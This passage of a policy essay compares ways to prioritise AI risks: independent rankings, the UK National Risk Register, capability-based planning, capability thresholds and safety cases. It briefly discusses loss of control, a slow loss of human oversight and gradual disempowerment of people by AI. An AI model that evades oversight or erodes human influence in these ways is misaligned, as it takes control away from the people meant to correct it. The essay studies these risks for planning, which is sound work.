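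Separating the ranking from the decisions would probably work best, though this too is an inference and the candidates haven't proposed it. An independent group, such as a national academy, would run the exercise, and each company, ministry and funder would answer for its own budget. American transport safety already works somewhat like this. The National Transportation Safety Board can't order changes after an accident, but the Secretary of Transportation must by law respond to its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

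A company could still publish a vague reply. The organizers could make this harder by asking for a specific reason that outsiders could check, such as that there is contrary evidence, that another body is responsible for the problem, or that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

### Putting AI on a national risk register

Some governments already compare AI with other dangers. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, with estimates of their likelihood and impact. Because it covers floods and terrorism as well as technology, it can help officials decide how much attention AI deserves in total, which an AI-only ranking can't do.

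Tech Monitor reported that AI first appeared in the register in 2023. The 2025 edition listed it as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over time. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers such risks separately from the sudden emergencies in the main register. The distinction is useful for AI because a cyberattack and a slow concentration of power need different preparation. But it may also be misleading, since a slow loss of human oversight could end in a sudden emergency.

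The 2026 edition of the National Risk Register added seven risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* linked the new cyberattack scenarios to the growing sophistication and spread of AI. Classifying risks by event avoids the Delphi study's overlap between causes and harms, because the register can list an attack on the water supply once, regardless of who carried it out or what tools they used. But because the register doesn't sort risks by cause, nobody can add up AI's contribution.

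The scores in the UK's National Risk Register are too coarse for choosing between similar risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, attacks on data centers, water systems and police systems all have a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a "moderate" impact. A widespread digital outage has a likelihood ranging from 1 percent to over 25 percent and an impact ranging from moderate to catastrophic. Wide ranges are an honest way to report uncertainty, but an official couldn't use these scores to decide which system to protect first.

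Loss of control is even harder to score. The House of Lords Library describes both its likelihood and its impact as uncertain. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include it, Jarvis, replying for the Cabinet Office, promised only to keep all risks under review (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Cabinet Office calls the register a planning tool, not a prediction, so a government could include loss of control to prompt preparations without claiming to know how likely it is.

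In capability-based planning, planners ask which abilities would help in many different emergencies, such as detecting an incident early or running a hospital without its computers. They can do this without estimating how likely each emergency is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies this approach to AI, which it suits because nobody knows which crisis will come first. But the approach works better for limiting damage than for preventing it, and planners still have to choose which abilities to pay for.

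### Thresholds and safety cases

Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of rankings. A threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add certain safeguards or stop. Each risk has its own threshold, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether cyberattacks matter more than biological weapons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* quotes similar advice from NIST, the US standards agency, that when risks are unacceptable, development and deployment should stop safely until someone can manage the risks.

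Thresholds can therefore control a single model more directly than a ranking could. But they work only for dangers that somebody can test for, and a company that writes its own thresholds can rewrite them. OpenAI was rewriting its thresholds just as Astra approached one. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Coggins and others whose title says that OpenAI's framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

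Shared thresholds would reduce this problem. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported on November 30, 2026 that OpenAI had called for leading developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new level of capability. Developers would first have to be able to monitor what their systems do. OpenAI wanted common rules so that cautious companies wouldn't lose business to reckless ones.

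A developer could provide that proof in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Because the developer has to make the argument, a missing test counts against release, whereas in a risk ranking, missing evidence can push a problem down the list.

Thresholds and safety cases are better than a ranking for deciding whether to release a model, but a funder can't learn from them where the next $10 million would do the most good. Even a perfect safety case for one model wouldn't show that nobody was studying how AI concentrates power. A ranking is better for finding neglected problems like this, so governments could reasonably use all three.

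### Is it worth trying?

The best argument for a ranking is that people are already setting priorities, often without explaining them. Saeri and colleagues cite NIST's advice that organizations must choose among risks because resources are finite, and they hope their estimates will help decision-makers choose. A published ranking would at least give outsiders something specific to dispute.

The best argument against a ranking exercise is that some of the most important dangers may not be separate problems. Saeri and colleagues discuss a paper by Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them. Governments and companies currently need people's work, thinking and consent, which gives ordinary people some power. If AI removes the need for all three, strikes, boycotts and votes may matter less. A list of scenarios might divide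 this process among unemployment, political manipulation and corporate power, each of which could look manageable on its own.

The organizers could either add a scenario for the whole process, which would break their own rule against overlapping scenarios, or accept an incomplete list. A ranking also takes up experts' time, and readers may treat its order as more certain than it is.

These are good reasons not to let a ranking set a budget by formula, but weaker reasons against a small trial by a funder that can act on the results. For example, if Open Philanthropy had spent $1 million of its $40 million for technical safety research on a ranking, the remaining $39 million would have had to do about 2.6 percent more good per dollar to make up the difference. A funder could publish its planned grants before the ranking and its actual grants afterward to show whether the ranking had changed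 them.
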